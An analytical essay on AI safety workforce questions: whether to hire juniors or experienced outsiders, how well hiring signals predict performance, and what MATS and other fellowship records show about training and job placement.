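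These results also don't apply directly to AI safety, where donors pay for many of the jobs and some teams have been doubling every year. But young programmers who can't find ordinary software jobs may apply to fellowships instead, which would make the applicant pool larger and more junior even if safety organisations changed nothing.

### Learning judgment without the routine work

Today's senior researchers mostly learned by doing the tasks that agents are taking over. Someone who spends a week on an exciting result and then finds a bug in the scoring script learns to be suspicious of the next one. After running enough experiments, they can often tell from a proposal that an experiment won't work. An employer who gives all the experiments to agents still wants people with this experience, but no longer gives juniors the chance to gain it.

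In the first-year example, the team had a net gain of 2.3 weeks of senior work. If agents could have done everything the junior produced, that output is worth almost nothing to the team, which instead loses nearly five weeks of senior time to supervision. The employer would have to make up that loss through the junior's later work, by which time other organisations would be keen to hire them. The field could therefore run short of seniors even if each team's decision not to hire juniors was sensible.

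Juniors who are given agents and left to work on their own may not learn much. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group was not significantly faster either. Within that group, people who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who had it write the code. The experiment covered a single short session, so it doesn't show whether the gap would last through a year of work.

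Agents might also help juniors learn faster. In Chen and colleagues' study, agents produced roughly 150 methods per failure and wrote a short paper about each method before seeing its result. A junior could read the papers, predict which methods would work and check those predictions against the results the same day. A researcher running every experiment by hand might need years to see that many results.

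No study has tested whether this kind of practice produces better researchers. It would also train only one part of judgment. A junior could learn which methods raise a benchmark score, but not whether the benchmark measures anything that matters for safety. Feedback on that question can take years because it depends on how later, more capable systems behave.

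## Choosing between an unproven junior and an experienced outsider

An employer with a vacancy can't wait years to find out whether a candidate has good judgment. Suppose a safety team has money for one more researcher. One applicant is a recent graduate who has finished a fellowship and wants to spend a career on AI safety. Another has written software for twelve years and started reading about AI safety last spring. The team can also turn both down and keep looking for someone with long experience in the field.

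*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a similar choice for senior operations posts, where the available candidates are mostly "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". "Aligned" here means sharing the organisation's concern about AI.

| Choice | Main risk | How a bad choice shows |
|---|---|---|
| Committed junior | Never learns to work without close guidance | After three or four months, supervision hours haven't fallen and the junior still waits to hear what to do next |
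| Experienced outsider | Does competent work on questions that matter little for safety | Results arrive on time but don't change what the team does next |
| Empty post | The work doesn't get done, or senior staff do it instead of their own | Projects slip or never start |

A struggling junior is easy to notice because someone senior loses hours every week. An experienced outsider working on the wrong things can go unnoticed for much longer, since their code runs and their reports are well written. The harm from an empty post is the hardest to see, because nobody records the experiments the team never ran.

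### Why seniority works as a signal

Seniority can be useful to an employer even if the extra years taught a candidate nothing relevant, as long as strong candidates are more common among experienced applicants.

Suppose that 10% of junior applicants and 30% of experienced ones would be strong hires, and that the employer's test passes 80% of strong candidates and fails 80% of weak ones.

| | 100 juniors | 100 experienced applicants |
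|---|---|---|
| Strong candidates | 10 | 30 |
| Strong candidates who pass | 8 | 24 |
| Weak candidates | 90 | 70 |
| Weak candidates who pass | 18 | 14 |
| Everyone who passes | 26 | 38 |
| Chance that someone who passes is strong | 8/26 = 31% | 24/38 = 63% |

The same test result is therefore worth much less when it comes from a junior. If b is the share of strong candidates in a group and a is the test's accuracy, the chance that someone who passes is strong is:

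chance = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

The employer could ignore juniors or test them again. Suppose the 26 juniors who passed take a second test that is just as accurate and whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. On average, 6.4 of the 8 strong juniors and 3.6 of the 18 weak ones pass, so a junior who passes both tests has a 64% chance of being strong. That is slightly better than the chance for an experienced applicant who passed once, but more than a third of the strong juniors fail one of the two tests.

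The errors of two hiring tests are rarely independent. Someone who codes well but picks pointless experiments could pass any number of coding tests, so the second test has to measure something different from the first.

The shares of 10% and 30% are only illustrative, and 30% may be too generous to outsiders. An excellent engineer at a bank won't necessarily be a strong safety researcher.

### Years of experience and later performance

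Research on hiring suggests that years of experience do little to predict job performance among the people employers hire. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) combined 81 samples of workers from many occupations. The correlation between earlier experience and job performance was .06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For experience relevant to the new job, it was only .07. Experience also had no relationship with how likely people were to leave.

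If experience and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .07 between them means that someone in the more experienced half of the staff has a 52% chance of being in the better-performing half, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

This doesn't show that the average student would do as well as the average veteran. Employers had already hired the people in the samples, and someone hired with little experience probably had other strengths that made up for it. Van Iddekinge and colleagues also found that experience predicted performance somewhat better when people had just started a job, which is the period that matters most to a team with little time for supervision. Few of the samples covered this period, though.

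Employers may nevertheless be relying more on work history, because AI has made other signals easy to produce. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com, which gave some workers a tool for writing cover letters. Letters became more closely tailored to the job, but the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. The fall was larger among experienced employers. Employers turned to workers' job histories instead.

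Because AI has ruined some of the other ways to assess applicants, an employer can end up relying on job history even though it is a poor predictor. This hurts juniors most, since a student has no long job history to show.

### The accuracy of other evidence

For decades, employers and psychologists overestimated how well hiring methods work. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, found that earlier researchers had adjusted their correlations upward too much. The revised figures were typically .10 to .20 lower.

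Structured interviews now rank first among selection methods, with an average correlation of .42 with job performance, according to *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers on a fixed scale. Tests of job knowledge average .40, work samples, in which candidates do a piece of the job, average .33, and unstructured interviews average only .19. The correlations vary widely across settings, and the figure for structured interviews is probably below .18 in about a tenth of them.

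Even the best of these methods is much weaker than the test in the pass-rate example. A correlation of .42 gives someone in the top half of interview scores about a 64% chance of being in the better-performing half. An 80% chance would require a correlation of about .81. As a rough guide, if a test is right 64% of the time, a junior who passes has a 16% chance of being strong, and an experienced applicant who passes has a 43% chance.

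References are harder to rank as predictors of performance. In a thesis combining earlier studies, Pajo (1996) found that references had an average correlation with performance of .15 before corrections and .32 after. The higher figure may be inflated by the overcorrection that Sackett and colleagues later identified. Differences in how structured the references were accounted for much of the variation between studies. OPM's *Reference Checking*, guidance from the US government's personnel office, rates references above years of education or experience. It recommends calling at least three people for about 20 minutes each and asking them all the same questions.

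The table ranks the kinds of evidence an employer might have about a junior. The order partly depends on judgment, because nobody seems to have measured how accurate the top two are for AI safety research.

| Evidence | What studies show | Main weakness for judging a junior |
|---|---|---|
| Joint work with the employer | No direct estimate, but it is the longest sample of the real job | Few juniors have had the chance |
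| Work trial | No direct estimate; shorter work samples reach .33 | A few days can't show months of independence |
| Work test | .33 for work samples in general | AI may have done the work |
| Calibrated reference | .15 to .32 for references in general | Depends on how closely the referee watched |
| Publications | A consistent but modest signal at MATS | Co-authors may have had the ideas |
| Degree | Education predicts less than references do | Almost every applicant has one |

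The employers whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 would rank calibrated references much higher, alongside joint work. They may be right, because the studies cover all kinds of references, including polite letters from people who barely know the candidate. One interviewee complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant". A mentor who has watched someone for three months and can compare them with ten earlier fellows can tell an employer much more.

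Grades predict job performance slightly better than the degree itself does. Across 114 samples, academic performance correlated .21 with job performance, though the correlation varied widely between settings.

Sackett and colleagues warn that work samples and job-knowledge tests don't suit entry-level jobs in which people learn the skills after they start. An employer who plans to teach juniors to design evaluations shouldn't reject applicants because they can't do it yet. Interviewers can still ask about a time when a project went wrong, but it is unclear whether structured interviews work as well with inexperienced people.

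### What MATS's records can predict

*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, an unsigned analysis of selection at MATS, is the closest thing to a test of these methods on AI safety researchers. It compares applications with the ratings that mentors later gave fellows for domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission. The applications included a coding-test score, education and counts of relevant experience. For the later two cohorts, they also included reviewers' scores for research independence, publications, technical skill and motivation.

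Together, these features explained 8% of the variation in ratings among 57 fellows in the seventh cohort, 34% among 67 in the eighth and 26% among 55 in the ninth. The commentary says the share was below 25%, but the analysis's own table shows higher shares for the eighth and ninth cohorts.

Groups this small make the features look more informative than they are. If the model used nine features in the eighth cohort, as the description suggests, nine columns of random numbers would explain about 14% of the variation on average. But selection makes the features look less informative, because only people MATS admitted were rated. If every fellow scored above 90 on a test, the score couldn't explain much of the difference between them, even if someone who scored 40 would have failed.

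MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that an admitted applicant had a 70–78% chance of outscoring a rejected one on the coding test, depending on the cohort. Among admitted fellows, scores had almost no positive correlation with mentors' ratings (−.11, −.18 and .02). An employer could reasonably use such a test to exclude people who can't program, but not to choose between two people who can.

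MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares application scores with results from an outside test, a five-hour take-home in research engineering used by a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran at MATS. Among the 87 people who completed the test, the correlation was .05, with a margin of error from −.17 to .26. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection.

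MATS has also tried to test research taste directly by asking applicants to assess an imaginary research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* found that mentors ranked 47% of applicants who exceeded expectations on the test as people they might take, compared with 12% of those who fell below expectations. This is promising, but it shows agreement with mentors' choices, not with later performance. The 24 applicants whom MATS caught misusing AI averaged 64 points, the same as the top group, so the score alone would not have identified them.

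MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers only the ninth cohort. The 32 fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65 out of 10 in their mentors' ratings, and the 54 without one averaged 7.31. Knowing whether a fellow had such a referee added no information beyond the reviewers' scores. The analysis recorded where referees worked but not what they wrote, so it doesn't test the calibrated references that employers value.

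According to MATS, a single overall impression accounted for 60–70% of the variation in mentors' ratings across the four qualities. A mentor who likes how fast someone codes may therefore also rate their judgment highly. An employer who wants to know about a fellow's independence should ask the referee for an example, such as the last time the fellow changed direction without being told to.

### Tests that AI can pass

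Take-home tests used to be one of the fairest ways for an unknown junior to prove themselves, but they are becoming hard to trust. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a test that Anthropic has used since early 2024 to hire performance engineers, who make its models run faster. More than 1,000 candidates have completed it, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic.

Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best candidates within the two-hour limit, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants*. Anthropic had to revise the test three times and eventually adopted tasks with unusual constraints, inspired by programming puzzles. Newer models are stronger, so any replacement may last only a few months. Puzzles also make the test less representative of the job.

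Interviewers could instead allow AI and test what the candidate adds. Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* says that reviewing AI-written code is an increasingly important skill and that its absence is easy to notice. A safety team might give candidates an agent's report with a serious scoring error and watch them look for it. This would also show whether a junior accepts AI output too readily, a habit that employers described to MATS.

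### What happened to experienced career changers

An experienced outsider avoids some of the junior's problems but often meets an employer who can't interpret their record. The 2026 interview study of career changers covered 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and 7 leaders or recruitment staff at organisations in the field. Three organisations said they struggled to interpret credentials from outside the field, and nine of the candidates didn't know which credentials would count.

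Five people on the hiring side described screening questions that depended on familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended or whether they used the right vocabulary. The answers can show interest in the field, but the questions favour a twenty-two-year-old who has spent a year in a university AI safety group over someone who ran a large engineering team. One reader of the study, with more than twenty years in public health, had heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety.

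The hiring processes were long. One senior professional applying to manage a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of work tests and a work trial. Another finished weeks of tests and then met a final interviewer who hadn't read them. Posts stayed open for months, and some organisations said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person.

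Employers had difficulties too. One received 670 applications for a special-projects post. Others received CVs that matched the advert suspiciously well, and one recruiter spoke to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. At one organisation, people with impressive operations careers did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

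The study is weak evidence about research jobs, because most of the career changers came from fields such as policy, law, operations and communications and were looking for non-research roles. Most had volunteered after reading an earlier article about the difficulty of getting hired, so people with a bad experience may have been more likely to come forward. The study also doesn't separate those who found a job from those still looking. It does show that people with long careers can still be rejected if employers can't tell what their experience proves.

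### An empty post against a wrong hire

Employers who leave a post open are weighing a wrong hire, which they can picture, against a vacancy, whose harms are easy to overlook. A simple calculation shows the losses from both.

Suppose an experienced outsider has a 50% chance of working out. If they do, they add the equivalent of two weeks of a senior's work each month, or 24 weeks over a year. If they don't, the team loses L weeks of senior work and the post is empty for the rest of the year. The expected value of hiring them now is:

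value now = 0.5 × 24 − 0.5 × L

The team could instead wait w months for someone with a 70% chance:

value of waiting = 0.7 × 2 × (12 − w) − 0.3 × L

| Cost of a wrong hire (L) | Value of hiring now | Longest wait worth making |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 9 weeks | 4.3 months |
| 20 weeks | 2 weeks | 6.3 months |
| 24 weeks | 0 weeks | 6.9 months |

If a wrong hire wastes six weeks, waiting eight months for a slightly safer candidate is a mistake. The figures in the table also hold only if the safer candidate is certain to appear. If there is only an even chance of that, and the first candidate will have taken another job, waiting isn't worthwhile in the first row and is worthwhile for less than five months in the second.

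The case for caution depends on L being large, which it can be in safety research. A wrong result may mislead other teams for months before someone finds the error. A new colleague may have access to unreleased models or confidential findings. In a group of eight, one person who needs constant help can slow everyone down, and a frustrated senior researcher may leave. Dismissing someone is slow and unpleasant, so a manager may put it off long after the evidence is clear.

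Some of the career changers found this caution odd in a field that takes large risks with grants. But a grant normally ends unless the funder renews it, whereas an employer has to act to end a permanent job. Employers can narrow that difference with a fixed-term contract or a trial. Some people MATS interviewed suggested four-week trials used only for hiring, which would let them see four or five times as many people as a three-month fellowship does. Four weeks is enough to rule out many unsuitable people, but probably not to confirm that someone is independent. Such a trial also suits juniors better than outsiders, since few people with a mortgage will leave a job for one.

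A reader of the interview study who had worked in regulated finance said firms there accept hiring mistakes as normal and worry more about unfilled posts. Jobs at those firms are standard, so a poor performer is easier to recognise and replace. A safety team that is still working out what the job involves has more reason to be careful, but it can also do more to limit the harm from a bad hire by defining the job better.

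By contrast, a team loses little in the short run by leaving a junior post empty. In the earlier first-year example, a junior who improved added only 2.3 weeks of senior work in the whole year. Most of the return from hiring a junior comes in the second year.

### From a vacancy to a decision

The employer should first write down what the new person will do in the first six months. A team that studies whether models hide information might want someone to repeat an existing evaluation on two new models, find where it gives wrong answers, and then design and run one improvement. This description is more useful than asking for "five years of machine learning", and writing it may show that the role combines two jobs. The skills that matter also depend on the work. In MATS's records, mentors in interpretability, who study the inner workings of models, gave more weight to maths and research skills,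 while those working on control and oversight favoured software engineering and soft skills.

The team should then base the test on that work. It could give both candidates the existing evaluation, an agent's attempt to run it, and half a day to explain which results they trust and what they would do next, using any AI tools the job allows. The team should write its scoring standards before reading the answers, and mark the answers without seeing names or CVs. A structured interview can follow, in which both candidates answer the same questions about their past projects. Three short calls to referees can cover what the test can't, such as how often the candidate needed help over several months and who chose the research question.

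Before comparing the candidates' results, the team should decide how much supervision it can offer. It might set aside six hours a week for the first three months and four for the next three, and name a supervisor who agrees to give up other work. If nobody can do this, the team isn't in a position to hire the junior, however well they did. The team should also consider how the outsider will learn enough about AI safety to choose useful questions, because that will take someone's time too.

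The team should compare the candidates only after that, by estimating how likely each is to finish the six months' work in the hours available. Years of experience can shift the estimate when there is little other evidence, but they shouldn't override a strong test, a detailed reference and a finished project. If the two are close, the outsider is usually the better choice for work that must be done this year, and the junior for a team that can wait until next year for most of the benefit.

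If neither candidate is good enough, the team should set a date to review the vacancy. It can then lower the standard, rewrite the job or cancel it.

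## Building places where juniors can be trained

An employer who turns down a promising junior because nobody has time to supervise them is relying on someone else to train them. In AI safety, fellowships usually do this. People also learn on AI companies' own programmes, in PhDs, as research assistants or alone on a grant, and they tend to get stuck at a different point on each route.

| Route | Length | Senior person's time | Cost | Where people get stuck |
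|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship (MATS) | 12 weeks, then 6–12 months more for most | At least an hour a week | About $57,000 for the 12 weeks | Finding a job afterwards |
| Company programme (Anthropic) | 4 months | Weekly research meetings in the pilot | About $125,000 | Finding work elsewhere if the company doesn't hire them |
| Residency (MATS) | 6–24 months | Little, since residents lead their own research | $155,000–$285,000 a year in pay | Getting in without a record of independent work |
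| PhD | Usually 3–6 years | Depends on the supervisor | No comparable figure | The years it takes, or a supervisor with other interests |
| Research assistantship | Varies | Regular contact on a shared project | No published figure | Moving from someone else's questions to their own |
| Grant to an individual | Often under a year | None, unless the person arranges it | Varies | Isolation and the search for the next grant |

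When MATS was raising money for 2026, it estimated that each additional fellow would cost $40,800. Fellows in summer 2026 got a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, which leaves $13,800 for housing, meals and everything else. For winter 2027, MATS raised the stipend to $19,200 and the computing budget to $24,000. If the other costs haven't changed, an additional fellow now costs about $57,000.

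Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, and spends about $15,000 a month on computing for each of them. Over four months, that comes to roughly $125,000 per fellow, not counting mentors' salaries.

Even a company programme may not teach people how the company works. OpenAI (2026) is running a safety fellowship from September 2026 to February 2027 and expects each fellow to produce a substantial paper, benchmark or dataset. OpenAI provides mentors but no access to its internal systems, so fellows can't practise the implementation work that frontier companies mostly give to their own engineers.

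A research assistant works on a senior person's project, so the senior person benefits from the supervision right away. Some fellowships are similar. In the stream that MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* describes, most fellows join one or two mentors on work that fits the mentors' current research. An assistant can become very good at running experiments this way without ever deciding which experiments to run.

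A PhD gives people more practice at choosing, but someone who starts in 2027 is unlikely to finish before 2030. Some people leave early. One respondent to a 2024 MATS alumni survey was pausing a PhD indefinitely to join Anthropic.

Individual grants offer the most freedom but the least help. Another alumnus in the survey found short-term grants too stressful, and a third called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Shared housing can reduce the isolation and the cost. CEEALAR, a residential centre for about 20 researchers and entrepreneurs at a time, set a full budget of £270,000 for 2026, or £13,500 per place. Not all of its residents work on AI safety.

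SPAR is even cheaper because it is remote and part-time and pays no stipend. It accepted about 300 people in one round, according to a comment in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. The commenter, who was defending MATS, would bet that the average SPAR participant's research has much less impact than the average MATS participant's.

### MATS from application to job search

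MATS chooses its mentors first. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports that 115 people applied to mentor, and the programme ran with 57 mentors and 98 fellows. In an earlier round, the selectors considered how much each mentor's research might reduce the risk from AI, and what the mentor would otherwise do with the time.

Fellows then apply to streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared agenda. For winter 2027, the first stage included two long written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants for empirical research who passed took one or two further tests of research taste and technical skill, including three to five hours of coding. Mentors could then add their own interviews and tasks. Finally, mentors rank applicants, applicants rank streams, and a matching process uses both rankings to make each successful applicant a single offer. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists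 an application deadline of 6 September 2026 and a start date of 19 January 2027, which leaves a 19-week wait, longer than the programme itself.

Fellows spend the early weeks settling on a project with their mentor. They usually submit a research plan about halfway through and present their results at the end. MATS tells them to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages. In winter 2023–24 the median fellow reported two hours a week and the average was three, according to MATS's review of that cohort. A research manager also meets most fellows weekly.

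After the 12 weeks, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. They need their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers assess their research plan and presentation without knowing whose work it is. MATS accepts about 80% of those who apply, and said in January 2026 that about 75% of all fellows continue. Fellows have to work much more autonomously during the extension, so it tests their independence better than the first 12 weeks do.

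Of the 63 fellows in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, 50 had applied for the extension by the time of the review and MATS had accepted 36. Mentors thought 41% of the fellows they assessed could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team within a year. MATS followed up the extension group in December 2024, within five months of the extension's end, and found 61% working full-time on AI safety. But 33% were independent researchers, 22% were doing a PhD, 17% had not found work, and only 6% were at technical safety organisations, a category that may leave out AI companies. If those groups don't overlap, most of the 61% must have been independent researchers or PhD students.

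These fellows had spent more than half a year in training, and few had moved into a job where an organisation would supervise them. At the end of the main programme, over 60% of the original cohort named their publication record as an obstacle. Funding had become a bigger worry than at the start.

### How research managers stretch a mentor's time

MATS used to offer optional coaching on productivity and careers. The coaches rarely spoke to mentors, and two fellows with the same mentor could have different coaches, so nobody noticed problems they shared. In autumn 2023, MATS tried having one staff member meet every week with each of the mentor Ethan Perez's fellows. The staff member asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, whether the fellow needed more computing power and whether they had feedback for Perez, then wrote Perez a weekly report. Perez said the notes were adding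 "almost all of the value" of the individual check-ins.

MATS assigned research managers to most fellows in the next cohort. The managers helped fellows plan, write grant applications and settle disagreements, while mentors concentrated on technical advice. Fellows also told their managers things they had kept from their mentors. A mentor's opinion affects whether a fellow gets into the extension, so admitting to a mentor that a project is going badly is risky.

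The same review asked fellows and mentors what this was worth to them over the ten weeks.

| | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work accomplished (median) | 10% | 10% |
| Productive hours gained (median) | 10 | 4 |
| Productive hours gained (average) | 21 | 8.9 |
| Grant they would accept instead (median) | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Grant they would accept instead (average) | $1,711 | $5,900 |

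The four hours a mentor gains aren't enough to supervise another fellow. At two hours a week, one fellow takes 20 hours of a mentor's time over ten weeks, so supervising one more would take the hours gained by five mentors. Using averages instead of medians, it would take between three and four mentors. Most of the hours gained went to the fellows. But the estimate may miss part of the benefit. 57% of mentors said they probably wouldn't have found the time to give this support themselves, so many fellows would have gone without it if there had been no research managers.

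A later post by MATS research managers gives a higher estimate. Fellows thought they got 18% more done because of research management, and each manager has about six fellows, which would mean a manager adds slightly more than one fellow's output. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager, called it "plausible but not obvious" that the numbers can be taken at face value. They are based on fellows' guesses about how much they would have done without research management, and the fellows mostly liked their managers.

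Research managers also have to understand the research. In the 2023–24 review, 40% of mentors with a research manager said it would help if the manager had more research experience. But research managers don't need to have led a safety team, so they are easier to recruit than research leads. One manager MATS hired had a neuroscience PhD and had spent 12 years at Google researching how people use its products.

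An employer could use the same arrangement, although none seems to have published results. In the earlier invented example, a new junior needs six hours of help a week and has to produce 15% of a senior's output to break even. If a research manager took over two of those hours, the junior would have to produce only 10%.

### What happened to the fellows

Fellowships often cite the share of alumni who stay in the field as evidence of their value. The published figures differ in which people they include and what kinds of work they count.

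| Source | Figure | People included | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | 78% | 72 alumni of the first four programmes | Working or interning in alignment, or researching it independently |
| MATS, 2025 | 80% | Alumni from before 2025 | Working on AI safety or security |
| MATS, late 2026 | 75% | Alumni from before 2026 | Working in AI alignment, transparency and security |
| Clay | About 80% | People who listed one of nine fellowships on LinkedIn | Clay's own judgment |
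| Anthropic, 2026 | Over 35% | Fellows from past cohorts | A full-time safety job at Anthropic |

When MATS advertised for its ninth cohort, it limited the 80% figure to people who had finished before 2025. An advertisement a few months later gave roughly the same figure for "alumni" without that limit. The newer 75% figure includes people who finished in 2025. If two-thirds of this larger group finished before 2025 and 80% of them are still in the field, then 65% of the 2025 alumni are in the field. Newer alumni have had less time to find work, so they may catch up. More people may also now be competing for the same jobs, or some older alumni may have left the field.

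Alumni who don't respond can change a result much more than that. Only 46% answered the 2024 survey, so the true share who stayed in the field could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the others had stayed, to 90%, if all of them had. The 78% also included 29% who were researching independently, so 49% of respondents had a job or internship in alignment.

A later survey of 123 alumni in 2025 has the same weakness. According to the unsigned analysis of MATS data, the respondents are probably unusually engaged and successful. Its table shows between 83% and 100% of respondents from each cohort at an AI safety organisation, but its commentary gives a range of "50–80%+". The table also lists all 18 respondents from the latest cohort at a frontier company, which is hard to believe. The answers about how MATS had helped are more useful. Alumni mentioned better research or technical skills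 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times, so they credited the programme with improving their credentials about as often as their skills.

Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more programmes, using the public profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA and GovAI. Some of the nine train people for policy or journalism. Clay produced the 80% retention figure quickly, partly with AI tools and without a formal definition of AI safety work, and asked readers to treat it as rough. People who left the field may also be less likely to mention a fellowship on LinkedIn.

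Clay's count of repeat fellowships is more reliable. Clay found that 11.1% of fellows had done another fellowship after the one in the sample and 12.4% had done one before. The share who did another afterwards was 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA. The sample included current fellows, who had not yet had the chance to do another, so the true rate is probably higher. Clay thought repeat fellowships were inefficient, because all nine programmes are supposed to lead straight to a job. A commenter replied that some people may need six months of training instead of three. Both could be right, and the profiles don't show how many repeat fellows had looked for a job first.

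Anthropic's first fellows programme lasted six months and took 10 to 15 people, and Built In reports that more than 80% of them produced papers. Anthropic says over 65% of the more than 200 fellows since early 2025 have published work. The programme is now two months shorter and recent fellows may still be writing, so the lower figure doesn't show that later cohorts were weaker. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined Anthropic, but the company doesn't break this down by cohort. It says "many more" went to other organisations but gives no number.

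These figures don't measure how much difference a fellowship made. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked fellows what they would have been doing without the programme. 24% said alignment research without a mentor and 13% said alignment research with one, so more than a third expected to be doing such research anyway. If a programme picks the most capable and committed few per cent of its applicants, many of them should stay in the field even when it teaches them little.

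### 2,000 fellows and 1,200 adverts

Zurek estimates 2,000 to 2,500 fellows for 2026. The best available comparison is the 80,000 Hours job board, which posted 3,654 AI safety and security jobs in the three years to March 2026, or about 1,200 a year. These include policy and operations jobs, and jobs for people with decades of experience. Even if every job posted in a year went to one of that year's fellows, roughly 800 to 1,300 fellows would not get one.

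Vacancies aimed at juniors are much scarcer. In June 2026, the eight organisations in the snapshot had about four openings that were clearly for early-career people. If each stayed open for 46 days, the median in Hannay's sample, the organisations would advertise about 32 such jobs a year.

Half of all fellows will not necessarily fail to find work, because one advert can lead to several hires and the three-year average probably understates vacancies in a growing field. Many jobs also never appear on a job board. For example, Anthropic may have hired 50 to 70 of its own fellows since early 2025, and they could all have moved straight from the fellowship to the job. Some fellows go on to a second programme or a PhD, and others return to an employer who gave them leave. Nobody has published how many fellows are looking for a job when they finish.

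Far more people finish fellowships each year than there are junior posts advertised, so adding fellowship places will mostly increase competition for those posts unless employers also create jobs.

### What MATS proposes

The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 suggested several changes to training. Four of these changes apply to technical work, and each would remove a different obstacle.

The first is a longer evaluation than a three-month fellowship allows. MATS's extension already provides this for most of its fellows, so the easiest improvement may be to show employers how fellows worked during it. Employers would learn more from a record of who chose the research question in month eight, and how often someone had to step in to help, than from the fellow's paper. However, longer programmes take more of supervisors' time, and supervisors are already in short supply.

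Some employers suggested four-week trials, hoping to assess four or five times as many people as a 12-week fellowship can. They could assess only about three times as many unless assessors gave each person less attention. MATS fellows spend much of their first month working out what to do, so a four-week trial would have to start from a ready-made task. It would therefore test how well people carry out work rather than how well they choose it.

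In winter 2023–24, Neel Nanda, who mentors interpretability research at MATS, admitted 30 people to a remote training phase of about a month that ended with a research sprint in pairs. He chose ten for the main programme, mostly based on how they did in the sprint. A training phase like this lets mentors see applicants work before choosing them, at a fraction of the cost of a fellowship. The other 20 also get some training, and previous trainees thought the phase was worth doing for its own sake.

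Standard mentor assessments would help employers who can't tell what a reference means. Mentors would rate every fellow on the same qualities, including independence and research taste. This is probably the best value of the four because mentors have already observed the fellows' work. However, mentors might give everyone a good mark. When MATS asked mentors in 2023–24 how strongly they believed each fellow should receive support to continue, the average was 8.1 out of 10. Asking mentors to rank a fellow against others they have supervised would separate fellows more clearly. Research managers could add a second opinion, but fellows might stop confiding in them if they knew employers would see the notes.

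The last proposal is to have fellows work in a large shared codebase, such as a big open-source project, where they would learn to navigate other people's code and coordinate changes. Fellowship projects can neglect these skills. One alumnus who had a job as a machine-learning engineer thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in that job, because the technical problems were harder than at MATS. The training would help most with engineering jobs at companies and large nonprofits.

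All four would make it easier to identify or prepare good juniors, but they wouldn't give employers more senior people to supervise those juniors, and the same employers described that shortage as the main constraint.

### What a funder could pay for

A funder with $1 million to spend could put it into more junior places, more research managers, experienced recruits or new organisations.

| Option | What $1 million might buy |
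|---|---|
| Junior places | About 17 more fellows at MATS |
| Research managers | Depends on salary; each supports about 18 fellows a year over three intakes |
| Experienced people | Three to six years of a researcher's time at MATS Residency salaries |
| New organisations | About seven seed grants of $143,000 |

Junior places are the easiest to add with money. In 2024, MATS described the applicants who just missed out as "generally quite talented". Selection is also noisy, so a larger intake would reject fewer good people by chance. But Zurek found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so funding for places isn't always the limit. More fellows also need more of senior researchers' time. In winter 2023–24, 95% of mentors said an additional fellow would take time from their own projects. At two hours a week each, 17 more fellows would need 34 hours of mentors'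 time every week.

Whether a research manager is worth the salary depends on which estimate the funder believes. If a manager raises each fellow's output by 18%, and a fellow's 12 weeks are worth the $57,000 they cost, then a manager with six fellows in each of three intakes adds about $185,000 of value a year. With the older median of 10%, the figure is about $103,000. But fellows and mentors said they would accept grants of only about $3,300 per fellow in place of a manager, or $59,000 a year. A good manager's salary could easily fall between these figures. Research managers are a better investment where mentors are remote or overloaded, and a worse one for experienced fellows. One experienced researcher in the 2023–24 cohort said the meetings weren't a great use of time.

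Experienced people cost more, and they may need months to learn which safety questions matter. But hiring them is the only one of the four options that directly adds supervisors. At the summer 2025 ratio of fellows to mentors, someone who mentored in all three intakes in a year could take on about five fellows that year. Zurek concludes that new training programmes would still be valuable if they aimed at more senior people or at posts that employers can't fill, and notes that nothing for mid-career professionals operates on the scale of university AI safety groups.

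MATS already turns away many would-be mentors, so another experienced researcher won't necessarily relieve the shortage just by being available. A funder would do more by paying an employer to hire someone who agrees to supervise two juniors, and paying for the juniors as well.

New organisations create jobs, and the returns from funding them can be very large. Manifund gives individuals budgets to award as grants. Its *Regranting in 2026* describes how four people awarded $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution and received $160 million, Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. Manifund calculates that if the original grant had been an investment, it would now be worth 53 times as much.

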